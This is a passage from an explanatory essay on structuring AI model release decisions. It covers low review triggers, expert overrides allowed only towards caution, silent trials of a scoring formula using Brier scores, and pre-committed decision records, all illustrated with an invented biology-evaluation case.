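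A developer can set the trigger for review much lower than the trigger for stopping, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review. In the invented case, the any-trigger rule would catch a model with a true success rate of 0.85 only 76% of the time. Starting a review at 30 correct answers out of 40 would raise that to 97%. The developer would also have to review weaker models more often. One with a true success rate of 0.70 would be reviewed 31% of the time, up from 6%.

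The Frontier Model Forum gives the same reason for erring towards further assessment: missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. It reports that many developers also commit to a fuller assessment after a set gain in performance or a set period of time, even if the model seems far from a threshold. A time-based trigger still works if the automated tests have become too easy to measure progress.

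The trigger should also specify what the review must produce. For this biology result, that could be a new set of questions, a practical test with people, and a written finding from someone outside the team that built the model. Otherwise, a busy committee could meet for ten minutes, note that 0.85 is within the margin of error, and release the model.

### Overrides only towards caution

Another mixture lets experts overrule the formula only to hold a model back. In the invented case, the equal-weight average of 0.417 would allow release, but experts could still hold the model. If the developer used the learned weights instead, the score of 0.575 would require a hold, and the experts could not overturn it. They could ask for a better test, strengthen the safeguards and have the model retested, or propose a different formula for future models.

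The evidence for this rule is indirect. Managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires, and sales forecasters' optimistic adjustments helped less than their pessimistic ones. Dawes adds an argument about fairness. When a university admits a low-scoring applicant because of a special talent, it rejects someone with a higher score who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. A developer makes a similar mistake if it searches for reasons to excuse a flagged model but doesn't search just as hard for hidden dangers in the models that passed.

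One-way overrides still cause needless delays. Suppose that 2 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a formula stops one of them along with 5 of the 98 safe ones. Experts then review the remaining 94. If they have a 50% chance of spotting the remaining dangerous model and needlessly stop 10% of the 93 safe ones, they cause about 19 needless delays for every dangerous release they prevent. Adding the expert review is therefore worthwhile only if a dangerous release is at least about 19 times as bad as a needless delay.

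A one-way override also gives the formula's designers an excuse to be lenient, because they can say the experts will catch whatever the formula misses. That would leave the decision to the experts again, and under commercial pressure they may not block a release. A formula with a one-way override therefore needs a cut-off that would be defensible without the override. The equal-weight rule here doesn't have one, because it would allow the release whatever the biology score.

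Every override should be in writing, with the name of the person who made it and the evidence that would show it to be wrong. A prediction such as "We expect novices using this model to complete at least twice as many steps in the laboratory trial" is easier to check than a statement such as "The biology result worries us", because the developer can find out within months whether the prediction was right.

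### A formula running silently

A developer that doesn't yet trust a formula can calculate its result for every release without using it to make the decision. Someone fixes the tests, weights and cut-off in advance, computes the score before the experts meet, and keeps it sealed. The experts write down their own predictions and decide as usual. Later, the developer compares the score and the predictions with what happened.

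Dawes similarly advised clinical psychologists to keep careful records of predictions about their own patients, made before they knew the results, because people remember the striking cases in which intuition beat a formula. In his own experience, a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though it had outperformed clinicians. Those errors were a good reason to drop the formula only if the clinicians made fewer, which the hospital could have checked by counting both in a silent trial.

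The developer has to choose outcomes that its own decision doesn't affect. Dawes repeats Einhorn's example of a waiter who expects a poor tip, gives the table less attention and then gets one. Safeguards and holds likewise affect the record of incidents. Later laboratory trials, or attempts by outside testers to break a fixed set of safeguards, provide fairer tests.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Suppose the experts give outside testers a 20% chance of breaking the safeguards within a month, and a formula that produces probabilities gives them 40%. If the testers succeed, the scores are

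experts: (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64

formula: (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36

and the formula did better, because a lower score is better. If they fail, the scores are 0.04 and 0.16, and the experts did better. One case proves little, so the developer would average the scores over many predictions.

Release decisions alone would supply too few predictions to compare. If a developer makes six release decisions a year and everyone also predicts six later test results for each model, there are 36 test predictions per participant to compare each year.

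Keeping the formula's score sealed throughout would be irresponsible if the score indicated a serious danger that the experts had missed. The developer can unseal it once the experts have committed to their predictions and decision, and require a second review if the formula's result is more worrying than their decision. The comparison should still use the experts' original predictions.

### What to record

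All these procedures depend on records the developer makes at the time. Without them, reviewers will tend to remember their old estimates as more accurate than they were. The records also need precise wording. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of "significantly" more harm is very hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of ten times as much damage would call for a review if the damage didn't rise.

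Before testing, the developer should write down:

- the tests it will run, how it will score and scale them, and which earlier tests it has dropped;
- the weights, limits and cut-off, and any calculation that connects them to a tolerated risk;
- who will make the decision and accept the remaining risk.

The decision file should contain the results for each test, including the number of questions and the margin of error. It should give every expert's estimate before and after discussion, not only the average. In the invented case, a note that the experts put the risk at 7.5% would hide the one who said 30%, whose reasons may turn out to be the most important thing in the file. If the developer overrode a rule, the file should include that rule's result.

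The developer should set dates for checking what happened after the decision. It should record how much each released model is used, along with any incidents and near misses. It should also keep records on the models it held back, including the results of any later tests. Without these records, nobody can tell how often the rule delayed a safe model.

Companies should keep the same records for models that only staff use. Ziosi and colleagues note that much less is known about how companies decide on internal use, though the most advanced systems are often used internally first.

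The Frontier Model Forum cautions that fixing a plan in advance can sometimes be undesirable, because evaluators often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. The developer can allow for changes by dating each one, giving the reason, and stating whether the person who made it had already seen the scores. A later reader should then be able to tell if someone dropped the biology test after seeing the 0.85.
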